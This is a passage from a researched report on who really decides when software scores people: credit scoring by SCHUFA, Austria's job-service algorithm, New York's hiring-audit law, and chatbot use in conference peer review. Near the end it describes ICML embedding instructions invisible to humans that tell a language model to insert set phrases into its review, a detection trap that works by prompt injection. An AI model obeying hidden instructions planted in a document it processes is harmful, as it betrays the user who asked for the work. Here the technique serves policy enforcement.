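An applicant who has to prove the score's role needs evidence from two companies:

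| Evidence | Who holds it | Whether the applicant can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| The date on which the score went to the bank | SCHUFA | Yes, in SCHUFA's letter |
| The score, and a risk rating for each type of data | SCHUFA | Yes, in SCHUFA's letter |
| How SCHUFA weighed the types of data against each other | SCHUFA | No |
| The lowest score the bank accepts | The bank | No |
| Whether an officer considered income or other facts | The bank | No |

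As Rijo describes, SCHUFA's letters to the people who later went to the Federal Court of Justice contained the first two items for the previous 12 months. The letters did not help to prove how the bank had used the score. A bank that relied on the score alone has little reason to say so in its refusal letter, since that could trigger Article 22. The demand for individual proof therefore favoured claimants whose bank had been unusually frank. SCHUFA may not know how the bank decided either, so ordering it to produce the missing evidence might have achieved little.

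Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, wrote that German civil courts had mostly carried on with "business as usual" after the European rulings. She accused them of defending their old position with new arguments and neglecting their duty to make EU law effective. The criticism is fair when applied to a rule of proof that hardly anyone could satisfy, but less fair to the lower courts in Bamberg and Bayreuth. Three weeks later, the Federal Court of Justice partly accepted the point.

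### The Federal Court of Justice's ruling of October 2026

ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports on four cases in which private individuals complained that SCHUFA's scoring was opaque and that the company gave them too little information about it. In October 2025, the higher regional court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell them more. On 21 October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, overturned those orders and sent all four cases back to Dresden.

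SCHUFA won because the Dresden court had not tied the duty to explain closely enough to an actual decision. A person can demand a full explanation of a SCHUFA score only if the score was decisive for something with significant consequences, for example if a company refused a contract because of it. In principle, the person has to prove this.

But the court made the proof much easier. Nicolas (2026) explains in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that applicants at first need to show only that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable decision about a contract followed promptly. A court will then presume that the score was decisive. Hubrig calls this the "lightning and thunder rule". It is practical because it relies on two dates that applicants can obtain, one from SCHUFA's letter and the other from the company's refusal. According to Rijo, the court's written reasons list six higher regional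 courts that had asked too much of consumers.

The presumption will sometimes be wrong. Suppose banks refuse 100 people shortly after receiving their scores. The score was the reason in 70 cases and low income in the other 30. Only 10 of the 70 have a letter that mentions the score. If a court requires each applicant to prove that the score was decisive, those 10 get an explanation and the other 60 who are entitled to one do not. If the court presumes that the score was decisive, all 70 get an explanation, and so do up to 30 others. SCHUFA can reduce that number by showing that a bank had another reason. It may not know the reason, but it can ask the bank more easily than the applicant can, because the bank is its customer. An unnecessary explanation also does less harm than a missing one, because SCHUFA only has to explain a score it has already computed and sold.

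The meaning of "promptly" is less clear when a lender takes several weeks to decide on a mortgage. The presumption may also not help rental applicants whose landlord asks them to bring their own credit report, because the landlord then gets the score from them and not from SCHUFA.

The judges moved a long way from the 2014 position on secrecy. If a score was decisive, SCHUFA has to explain how it rated each type of data and weighed those ratings against each other, and it cannot refuse merely by calling the method a business secret. Its 2023 letters would not be enough, because they gave a risk rating for each type of data but did not show how much each rating counted. Someone who reads that their credit history is good and their recent borrowing risky cannot tell which mattered more. The Dresden court still has to decide how detailed the explanation must be and check whether each score was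 decisive. The claimants have to rewrite two requests that the judges found too vague.

The judges also questioned whether the right to an explanation covers the "base score". SCHUFA computes it only for consumers who ask about themselves. No bank has used it, so there may be no decision to explain.

Hubrig objects that people can now examine the scoring method only after a score has harmed them. She argues that the ruling turns a right to information into a way of limiting damage, and that citizens should be able to question such a system before it excludes them. The objection is strongest for someone who suspects a mistake and is about to apply for a mortgage. They can already get the data that SCHUFA stores about them, which will expose a wrong entry. But until a lender has turned them down, they can't demand to know how much that entry affects their score, or whether SCHUFA has put them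 in an odd comparison group.

SCHUFA began to change its practice while the cases were pending. Since spring 2026 it has been introducing a new score with 12 published criteria, which may answer some of the claimants' questions for future customers. Hubrig doubts that the criteria are as transparent as SCHUFA's publicity suggests. SCHUFA also adopted the new score voluntarily, whereas the ruling concerns what it must disclose.

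German legislators have created a separate rule on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which was due to take effect on 20 November 2026. PayTechLaw described the draft as a specific legal basis for computing scores, using the exception in Article 22 for decisions that national law authorises. If the rule meets the requirements of EU law, a score can be a decision and still be lawful, so SCHUFA will gain less by denying that its score is one. Applicants who want the explanation provided for in Article 15 will still need to establish that the score was decisive.

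### The customer who could not show a decision

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, reached a similar limit in June 2026. In April 2021, a man had asked a credit bureau what data it held on him. Its records showed that a mail-order company had looked up his score on 14 April 2019. The company used such scores when deciding whether customers could pay by invoice or in instalments, and its system could refuse those options automatically if the score was poor.

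A lower court held that the credit bureau had to explain the score because scores were a decisive factor in how the bureau's customers dealt with people. The bureau appealed, and its lawyers questioned whether it was enough that the bureau had perhaps contributed "somehow, somewhere, sometime" to an automated decision. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed that this was not enough. The right to an explanation concerns a score behind a specific decision, and the lower court had not established that the mail-order company had made any such decision about this man. He still had no final answer more than five years after his request.

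Germany's new presumption would not clearly have helped him, because it starts from a refusal, and shoppers may not always notice one. If a website leaves payment by invoice off the list of options, a customer who has never seen the full list has no reason to think that anybody assessed them. A right that begins with a known refusal therefore depends on people being told that a score was used, and it gives the least protection to those whose refusals are hardest to notice.

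### Three groups of job seekers

In the Austrian case, the same institution both built the score and employed the people who were to use it. The Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), the public job service, began work in 2016 on a system to estimate job seekers' chances. It intended to require all its advisers to use the system from 1 January 2021.

The software estimated how likely a person was to be employed for a certain number of days within a certain period, and put them into one of three groups. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023) lists the software's inputs: age group, gender, nationality group, education, health impairments, duties to care for others, occupational group, employment history, the regional labour market and how long the person had been with the AMS.

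| Predicted chances | Rule in the published model | What the AMS planned |
|---|---|---|
| High | More than a 66% chance of at least 90 days' work within 7 months | Little extra help, because these people would probably find work themselves |
| Middle | Everyone else | Most of the expensive support, such as training |
| Low | Less than a 25% chance of at least 180 days' work within 24 months | Cheaper and less intensive support, partly from outside counselling centres |

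The plan had an economic rationale. Training is wasted on someone who would find a job next month without it, and the AMS expected it to achieve little for people with very poor chances. A person could therefore lose access to training because their score from the software was either too high or too low. Someone with a 26% long-term chance of finding work could be offered a course denied to someone with a 24% chance, although no adviser could tell the two apart by talking to them.

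The software left out motivation, ability to help oneself, addiction, debts and housing. Advisers were supposed to find out about these in conversation. Suppose the software puts a 56-year-old with a health impairment in the low group, and she tells her adviser that a former employer has promised to take her back if she completes a short course. A good adviser would ignore the group and book the course. Whether the system made solely automated decisions depends largely on how often advisers would have ignored the group in this way.

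The official guideline required the adviser to discuss the result with the job seeker and use it to start a joint assessment of strengths and obstacles before they agreed on a plan. If the job seeker explicitly disagreed with the adviser about their chances, the adviser had to record this. As the court describes the guideline, this duty did not cover cases in which the adviser disagreed with the software, so the required notes alone would not have shown how often advisers overrode it.

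### The ban of 2020 and the court rulings after it

On 16 August 2020, Austria's data protection authority prohibited the AMS from processing data in this way as of 1 January 2021, unless it had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority reasoned mainly that a public body needs a sufficiently precise law before it may profile people, and that the law on the AMS set out only its general tasks. It considered that profiling produced new information about a person and that legislators should have authorised it expressly.

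The authority also thought that Article 22 applied. It accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but considered that these guidelines did not bind the AMS and that nobody outside it could review compliance with them. Consultations had also become shorter, so advisers might routinely adopt the calculated value.

The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban on 18 December 2020, two weeks before the planned start. It held that the guidelines bound every part of the AMS and clearly gave the decision to the adviser, and that the AMS had instructed and trained advisers not to accept results without question. It said the point about short consultations concerned whether the AMS would make sure that its staff used the system lawfully, which was not part of the case, rather than whether the system itself was lawful.

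This separation makes sense for some kinds of misuse. A database does not become unlawful because an employee might look up a neighbour in it. But an adviser who accepts the group the software assigns because there are only a few minutes for the conversation is using the system as a busy person can be expected to, and whether Article 22 applies depends on how much the person contributes. If a court leaves out the working conditions, it can only examine the decision as the institution has described it.

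The data protection authority appealed, and on 21 December 2023 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set the judgment aside. The Court of Justice had ruled on SCHUFA two weeks earlier, and the Austrian court adopted the test from that ruling, as it noted in a later judgment on credit scoring. Under this test, profiling is itself an automated decision if its result strongly guides what someone else then does and thereby significantly affects the person profiled. The adviser's right to make the final decision therefore no longer settled the matter, since a bank officer also makes the final decision on a loan.

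The test also fits the job service, although its situation differed from the one in the SCHUFA case. The Court of Justice had been worried about two companies that each shifted responsibility to the other. The AMS was responsible for both the method and the decision, so it could not claim ignorance of either. It could still have shifted responsibility to its advisers, who would have had to justify results they had not calculated.

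In September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled again and found that the advisers kept the decision. The system had still never run nationwide.

### What could have shown that advisers decided

The system had never been in everyday use across Austria, so no court could observe how advisers behaved with it in those conditions. The evidence described in the 2023 judgment consists of guidelines, instructions and training. These show that the AMS intended its advisers to decide, and a court may reasonably give an institution some credit for careful preparation, but they do not show that advisers would have had the time, confidence or information to disagree with the system.

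Germany's Federal Court of Justice presumes from the order of events that the score influenced the bank, and leaves it to SCHUFA to show otherwise. In Vienna, by contrast, the instructions to staff helped the job service establish that the score would not be the decision. Neither inference proves what happened in an individual case. But a bank or job service, unlike an applicant, can produce records of its reasoning, which is a good reason to put the burden of evidence on the institution.

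The AMS could have run a limited trial comparing job seekers just above and just below the border between two groups. This would have been better evidence than a count of overrides. Job seekers with predicted chances of 24% and 26% are almost identical, so advisers who form their own judgement should offer them training at nearly the same rate. If 45% of people just above the border got training and only 15% of those just below it, the gap would very probably be due to the group they were assigned to, not to differences between the people.

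Such a gap would not prove that advisers were deferring to the software, because the AMS might have reserved most training places for the middle group, leaving advisers who disagreed with a classification unable to act on it. The result would be the same for the job seeker, but the remedy would differ. Advisers who defer may need more time or a different screen, while advisers without places to offer need a budget that lets them act on their judgement. If there were no gap, the AMS would have had strong evidence that advisers were using their discretion, but also some reason to doubt that it needed the groups.

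The AMS could also have tested, without a nationwide launch, whether advisers caught planted errors, such as a recently qualified nurse with several job offers placed in the low group. If they had, that would have supported its claim far better than a training certificate.

However, the timing made good evidence hard to get. The authority acted before the start date, when it could still prevent harm but had only documents to examine. If it had waited a year, it would have had records of real decisions, but the system would already have sorted many thousands of people. Allowing the system temporarily in a few offices, on condition that the AMS published the results, would have avoided both problems.

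### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law. The current text is worded as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. The proposed text would say that organisations may make such decisions in those three situations. It would also make clear that an organisation can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

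That clarification would matter to lenders because, under the current wording, an applicant can argue that a bank does not need to automate a refusal if an employee could read the file. The amendment would remove this argument, so a bank could more easily admit that its refusals are automated and would have less incentive to employ a token reviewer. Some incentive would remain, because a bank that admits this must still offer human intervention and an explanation. The word "solely" would stay, along with the disputes about how much a person has to contribute.

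The package was still under discussion in March 2026, when the German law firm Loschelder (2026) reported on the proposed changes to the right of access. Those changes could affect applicants as much as a new Article 22 would, because applicants use the right of access to ask for an explanation.

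## New York City's hiring law and employers who judge their own use of software

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to hiring software only if the software's output carries enough weight in the decision. Employers judge this themselves before they use the software, whereas in Germany a court decides whether a lender drew strongly on a score after the lender has refused an applicant. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since 5 July 2023.

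### What employers must do

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. It can give this information in a general notice on its careers page.

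The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. In an example from DCWP's rule, software selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%). Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an "impact ratio" of 0.979. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a low ratio can keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

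For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, object that such measures do not reflect how employers use the tools. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group score above the median. The two shares are equal, so their ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview.

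Under New York City's AI hiring rule, candidates can ask for an alternative process, but employers do not have to provide one. This is weaker than the right to "opt out" that the law firm DLA Piper describes in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The law bases an employer's duties on how much the software's score counts in a hiring decision, but it never requires the employer to publish that weight, either in the notice or in the audit summary.

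### Which software the law covers

A tool must meet four conditions:

- It predicts or classifies, and a computer at least partly chooses the inputs and their weights to improve accuracy. A formula with weights that people set by hand, like the French ministry's spreadsheet, falls outside the law.
- It produces a simplified output, such as a score, tag, recommendation or ranking. A transcript of an interview does not count.
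- The employer uses it to decide whether someone who has applied for a job, or is up for promotion, should advance. Early screening counts, but searching a database for people to invite does not.
- The output serves to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

The rule that DCWP adopted in April 2023 limits the last condition to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions. DLA Piper described the same test in January 2026.

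DCWP's first draft, in September 2022, also covered using an output to "modify" such conclusions. If a recruiter ranks a candidate third and the software's score moves them down to eighth, the software has modified the recruiter's conclusion but arguably not overruled it. DCWP said it had revised the definition to give it "greater focus". DCWP also widened another part by dropping a requirement that developers refine the model with particular testing methods.

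*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 46 public comments on the last draft and interviews with 17 people working with the law. Civil society groups often asked DCWP to remove the "substantially assist" condition because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and DCWP did. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

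### Three employers with the same software

Suppose a bank, a retailer and a hospital buy the same program, which gives each applicant a score out of 100. Recruiters also mark each CV and a written test out of 100.

| Employer | How it uses the software's score | Part of the rule that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Rejects everyone below 50 and considers nothing else at this stage | The score is the only factor |
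| Retailer | Counts the score for 40%, the CV mark for 35% and the test for 25% | The score outweighs every other criterion |
| Hospital | Counts the score for 20%, the CV mark for 50% and the test for 30%, then removes anyone whose score is below 30 from the recruiters' shortlist | The score overrules the recruiters' conclusion |

All three need an audit. The retailer can avoid the audit, and the duty to give applicants notice, by counting the software's score for 37% and the CV mark for 38%. This changes an applicant's total by only 3% of the difference between the two marks, so someone with 80 from the software and 60 for their CV loses 0.6 of a point. Few applicants would get a different result.

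The retailer might not have to change its formula. It could combine the CV mark and the test into one criterion, "recruiters' assessment", which counts for 60%. Every applicant's total stays the same, but the software's 40% is no longer the largest weight. DCWP might reject this as a trick, but its rule does not define "criterion".

Groves and colleagues describe the test as whether the software is the primary or majority reason for a selection, but the rule requires only that the software have the largest weight, which can be well below half. A score that counts for 28% triggers the duty if three other criteria count for 24% each, while a score that counts for 45% does not if a single other criterion counts for 55%. The law can therefore cover an employer that relies on software less than an exempt employer does.

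Stated weights can also mislead, as the French auditors found with school subjects. Suppose the retailer has switched to weights of 37% for the software's score and 38% for the CV mark. Its recruiters give nearly every CV between 68 and 72 and nearly every test between 65 and 75, while the software's scores run from 20 to 95. The CV mark can then separate two applicants by at most 1.5 points and the test by 2.5, but the software can separate them by almost 28. The software would largely determine the ranking, although the CV mark has the larger stated weight. The rule does not specify whether an employer should compare the stated weights or the actual influence of each score.

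### A search of 391 employers' websites

In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the documents that the law requires. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its pages on two job sites, and the researchers then checked what they had found. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, report the counts:

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
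|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both. The 5% rate for published audits can't be generalized to all the city's employers, because the researchers drew the 391 at random from a list of 511 that consisted mainly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates or offered prominent internships. They had also added employers whose audits they had found in a pilot search. The pilot had identified 14, so the rate among otherwise similar employers was probably lower than 5%.

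A low rate still does not prove that employers were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call the problem "null compliance": an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. They give seven possible explanations, which have different consequences under the law's text:

| Why a search might find nothing | Whether the employer has broken the law |
|---|---|
| It does not use such software | No |
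| It has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers its use |
| It has concluded that the law does not cover its use | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the software |
| It has an audit but keeps the results to itself | Yes, if the law covers its use |
| It sends notices by email or post | No, but it must still publish the audit |
| It has published the documents where visitors rarely find them | Probably, because the rule requires a conspicuous place |

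The researchers also asked employers directly, with help from the consumer organisation Consumer Reports. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Some of those may use no software, and some may have judged correctly that their use was exempt. But some employers said on their websites only that they did not rely "solely" on software, which rules out just the first part of the test. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

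Later searches found more audits, though still few. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had located 44 reports covering 116 audits. The search took hundreds of hours because they knew of no public register kept by the city. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and cite an industry report that over 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. Some of that software may only store and sort applications, so 98% can't be taken as the proportion that needed an audit.

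### The state comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the auditors assessed whether the department had designed and implemented an effective system. DLA Piper reports that they judged it "ineffective".

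DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same set and found at least 17 potential problems. One company can have several problems, and these were only potential, so the count doesn't show how many companies broke the law. Both reviews covered the same material, so the difference must come from how careful or strict each was. According to the auditors, DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

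If DLA Piper's description is correct, the review covered companies that had published audits and so had mostly accepted that the law applied to them. Checking their documents more carefully would not show whether the 23 employers in the Cornell study were right to consider themselves exempt.

DCWP relied on complaints to find other violations. The auditors made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for public services, and 75% of those about hiring software never reached the department. Better call handling would solve only part of this problem, because DCWP's guidance asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, which applicants are unlikely to know if the employer has not told them it uses one.

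### The incentive to report a small share

An employer that admits to giving software the largest weight must pay for an annual audit, notify candidates and publish figures that a rejected applicant could use in a discrimination case. It avoids all of this if it says the weight is smaller. The employer, which is the actor in Bovens's terms, therefore decides whether it must answer to a forum, because the law does not require it to file a calculation or let anyone else check its conclusion.

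Fines do little to offset this. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, based on the $1,500 daily maximum for a repeated violation. The total could be higher because each failure to notify a candidate is a separate violation, but the chance of being fined at all matters more. If an audit costs $20,000 a year and an employer puts the chance of a $547,500 fine at 2%, the expected fine is $10,950, so ignoring the law is cheaper even before the employer considers the risk of lawsuits.

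That risk may be the stronger motive. Wright and colleagues examined 386 impact ratios in published reports, and only nine were below 0.8. But auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This suggests that employers publish mainly good results, though the auditors' recollections are not a representative sample, and the tools behind the published reports may be better.

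Employers can understate, without lying, how much of a hiring decision they leave to software. A personnel manager who asks whether the software makes the decisions will be told that recruiters do, and may never work out which criterion separates the candidates.

The exemption can also do good if it leads employers to rely less on software. One company told the Cornell researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. But the imagined retailer gets the same exemption by moving three percentage points, so a change in an employer's status is poor evidence that its practice has changed.

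### The employers' reply

Employers can reply that most hiring software only advises recruiters, and that they are following the rule as DCWP wrote it. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) concluded that a use outside the three situations appears to need no audit, and Littler likewise told employers that the law covers an output only if they use it in one of those ways. An employer that shows recruiters a score as one minor factor among many is not evading the law.

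In 2024, the researchers critical of the law partly agreed about the facts. Neither Wright and colleagues nor Groves and colleagues knew of a product that fully replaced human judgement in hiring. The ICO has since found that many British employers are probably making solely automated decisions, which weakens this reply.

Software can "only advise" and still fall under the law. The retailer's recruiters might be free to depart from the total in every case, but a score that counts for 40% of it would still have more weight than any other factor. The employers' reply is a good defence only if they can show what other factors counted and how much weight each had.

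Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that produces a simplified score or ranking from applicants' data, however the employer claims to use it and however much weight it gives the result. The bank, the retailer and the hospital would then have the same duties, and the retailer would gain nothing by adjusting its percentages. But an employer that barely looks at the score would pay as much for an audit as one that follows it blindly, so it would lose a reason to rely on software less. A notice costs far less than an audit, so the city could require notices from every employer that uses such a score, which would at least let applicants know to ask about it, and require audits only from those that rely on it heavily.

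### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff and write down its procedures. It also promised to interview companies and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Interviews could help establish whether an employer is exempt, but a demonstration of the software alone would not, because the bank, the retailer and the hospital would all show the same program.

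The department also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who formerly headed consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that he made algorithmic decision-making one of his early priorities, along with pricing, subscriptions and worker protections. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased DCWP's budget and staff, and the department has a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools.

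It is less clear whether DCWP can demand the records it needs. Wright and colleagues wrote that Local Law 144 gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, but discusses this power mainly in connection with the city's consumer protection law. As of early December 2026, DCWP does not appear to have announced a case against an employer under Local Law 144.

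To check the retailer's claim that it is exempt, investigators would need each applicant's three marks and the final ranking, from which they could estimate the effective share. They would also need to know whether recruiters saw the score before marking the CVs.

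## Peer reviewers who pass their judgement to a chatbot

In the cases so far, the institution chose the software and knew it was in use. At scientific conferences, peer reviewers sometimes get their judgement from a chatbot without telling the organisers. The organisers then announce decisions they believe people made, and they couldn't say how much of the judging was delegated to chatbots even if they wanted to.

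### How a machine-learning conference selects papers

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at large annual conferences. The organisers send each paper to several reviewers, many of whom have their own papers under review. Each reviewer writes an assessment and gives a score, usually without knowing who the authors are. The authors can reply, and the reviewers may change their scores. An area chair, a more senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers, then weighs the reviews and decides whether the conference should accept the paper.

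For the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, according to the organisers' retrospective. ICLR accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions, or 27.4%. Authors withdrew about a quarter of the papers and the organisers threw out 779 for breaking rules, so ICLR accepted 39% of the papers that got a decision.

Area chairs do not normally repeat the reviewers' work, so if a reviewer has not read the paper, the area chair may be relying on an expert reading that never happened.

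### Undeclared use at ICLR 2026

ICLR's rules, published beforehand, allowed reviewers to use a language model to improve their grammar and clarity, but they had to disclose it and take responsibility for everything in the review. A reviewer who had a model write the whole review risked breaching the code of ethics, either through the model's false statements or by exposing a confidential paper.

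In November 2025 Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI had written 21% of the ICLR reviews, or 15,899 (Emi, 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*). ICLR makes its reviews public, so the company could run its detector on all of them. The detector sorts texts into five classes, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated, and it found some AI involvement in more than half of the reviews. To measure false positives, the company also ran it on reviews from 2022. It labelled none of them as fully AI-generated, about 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited by AI, and about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited.

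This check shows that the detector rarely mistakes unaided human writing for a chatbot's. It does not cover reviews that a person and a chatbot wrote together. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested that case. They took human reviews from 2017 or earlier, had language models rework them or write new ones, and ran the company's detector on the results:

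| How the review came about | Share that the detector labelled "AI" |
|---|---|
| A person wrote it alone | 0% |
| A person wrote it and a model polished the language | 3.1% |
| A person supplied the main points and a model wrote it up | 92.6% |
| A model wrote it from the paper alone | 97% or more |

Careful polishing cannot explain Pangram's 21%, because an error rate of 3.1% would produce only about 2,400 false labels even if reviewers had polished all 76,139 reviews. The third row is the bigger problem, because a person made the judgement in those reviews, yet the detector nearly always labelled them "AI". Saha and colleagues conclude that the 21% probably includes many such reviews. The estimate is good evidence that software wrote the words of roughly a fifth of the reviews, but much weaker evidence about who formed the opinions.

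Authors can make the same mistake when they read a review. Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* reports that a researcher, Poisot, was angry to receive a review that still contained the chatbot's line "Here is a revised version of your review with improved clarity and structure". That line suggests that the reviewer had given the chatbot a draft, but it doesn't show who wrote the draft.

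Emi gives another reason to think reviewers delegated more than the wording. Reviews with more AI text tended to give higher scores, whereas polishing the wording shouldn't affect scores. This is suggestive, but reviewers who use chatbots may be more lenient, or know less about the subject, than those who don't.

ICLR responded that it would use detectors only to pick out reviews for closer inspection, and that area chairs would have to identify the poor ones. Reviewers who had posted false claims or invented references could have their own submissions rejected. The organisers ran two detectors on every review and emailed area chairs about those that both labelled entirely AI-generated. Area chairs were to treat this as one sign of low quality, like extreme brevity. ICLR said it would remove repeat offenders from its reviewer pool, but its retrospective does not give the number of reviews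 picked out or reviewers removed.

This was a sensible use of a fallible detector, but it checked the quality of reviews, whereas ICLR's rule was about disclosure. A reviewer who secretly submitted a competent chatbot review had little to fear from it. Authors were unlikely to expose these reviewers because, as Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) points out, they have little reason to report a favourable AI review.

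### A labelled AI review at AAAI-26

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) took the opposite approach for its 2026 conference and supplied AI reviews itself. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that all 22,977 papers sent for full review received a clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. The AI reviews gave no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer. The system examined each paper in stages, then criticised and revised its own draft review. It reviewed all the papers in under 24 hours at a cost of less than a dollar each, using computing credits donated by OpenAI.

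The organisers also planted 783 errors in copies of published papers to see whether the system would notice them. It caught 64%, compared with 43% for a single request to the same kind of model. It did best on technical correctness (76%) and worst on errors about a paper's significance (45%). Human reviewers did not take the same test, so these figures do not show whether they or the system would do better.

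In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, including spotting technical errors. They also found the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor points and to contain technical errors. Among reviewers and senior committee members, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not.

The 13.8% is not a reliable measure of the AI reviews' influence on decisions. A changed evaluation need not change a decision, and people may not notice what has influenced them. Members of a committee of more than 28,000 returned 1,434 questionnaires about AI reviews, and those who liked or hated the experiment were probably keener to answer. Every paper had an AI review, so there was no comparison group without one.

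AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) answered the question of who is responsible when an AI review is wrong by stating that people make all the decisions. It also told authors that they could rebut the AI review as they would a human one. But authors could reply only if their paper passed the first phase. If an error in the AI review contributed to an early rejection, the authors saw it only when it was too late to rebut it.

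For its 2027 conference, AAAI shows reviewers the AI review only after they have submitted their own, so the organisers get a human judgement that the software has not influenced. However, the senior members who recommend decisions also get an AI summary of the reviewers' discussion, which could omit something without their noticing, as could Stony Brook's summaries of application essays.

### Two sets of rules at ICML 2026

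The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) let reviewers choose their tools but tried to control how they used them. Policy A prohibited language models entirely. Policy B allowed reviewers to use one to understand the paper, search for related work and polish their text. They could not ask it for a summary, for strengths and weaknesses or for questions to put to the authors. Authors could insist on Policy A for their paper only if those who were also reviewers were willing to follow it themselves.

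In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain that a single rule would have alienated a large group. In a small survey of past reviewers (74 replies), about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred permission. About half of the respondents said that, as authors, they would have required the ban.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers then checked whether Policy A reviewers kept their word. Each paper sent to reviewers contained an instruction, invisible to people, that told a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. A review containing both phrases had almost certainly involved a chatbot, and a person checked every match. The organisers put the chance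 of wrongly identifying even one review at 0.0001. Unlike a detector that judges style, this method does not penalise people whose own writing resembles a chatbot's.

ICML found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, that broke its ban on chatbots. They came from 506 reviewers, 51 of whom had used a chatbot for more than half of their reviews. ICML deleted the offending reviews and removed those 51 from the reviewer pool. ICML required each paper to have one of its authors nominated as a reviewer, and 398 of the offenders held that role. It rejected the 497 papers connected with them, about 2% of all submissions. The ban had applied only to reviewers who chose it or said they would accept either policy.

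The true number was almost certainly higher, since the organisers expected to catch only careless copying. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an anonymous survey after the conference in which 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. If we assume that half of the 17,000 reviewers worked under the ban, the organisers caught about 6% of them. The survey figure also includes reviewers who only asked a chatbot to explain a concept, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% of reviewers admitted at least one use that it did not allow. The hidden phrases could not expose them, because they were allowed to give the paper to a chatbot.

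ICML had also assigned some willing reviewers to a policy at random. Dudík found that the assignment had almost no effect on scores, reviewers' confidence or final decisions, and that reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. This is reassuring about the choice of policy, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of chatbots, because the experiment compared two rules that many reviewers broke. Suppose 22% of reviewers used a chatbot under the ban and 60% did under the permissive policy, and that using one raised a score by 0.2 points. The average scores would differ by only 0.08 points. The average difference could also be near zero if chatbots helped some papers and harmed about as many others.

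### Instructions that authors hid in their papers

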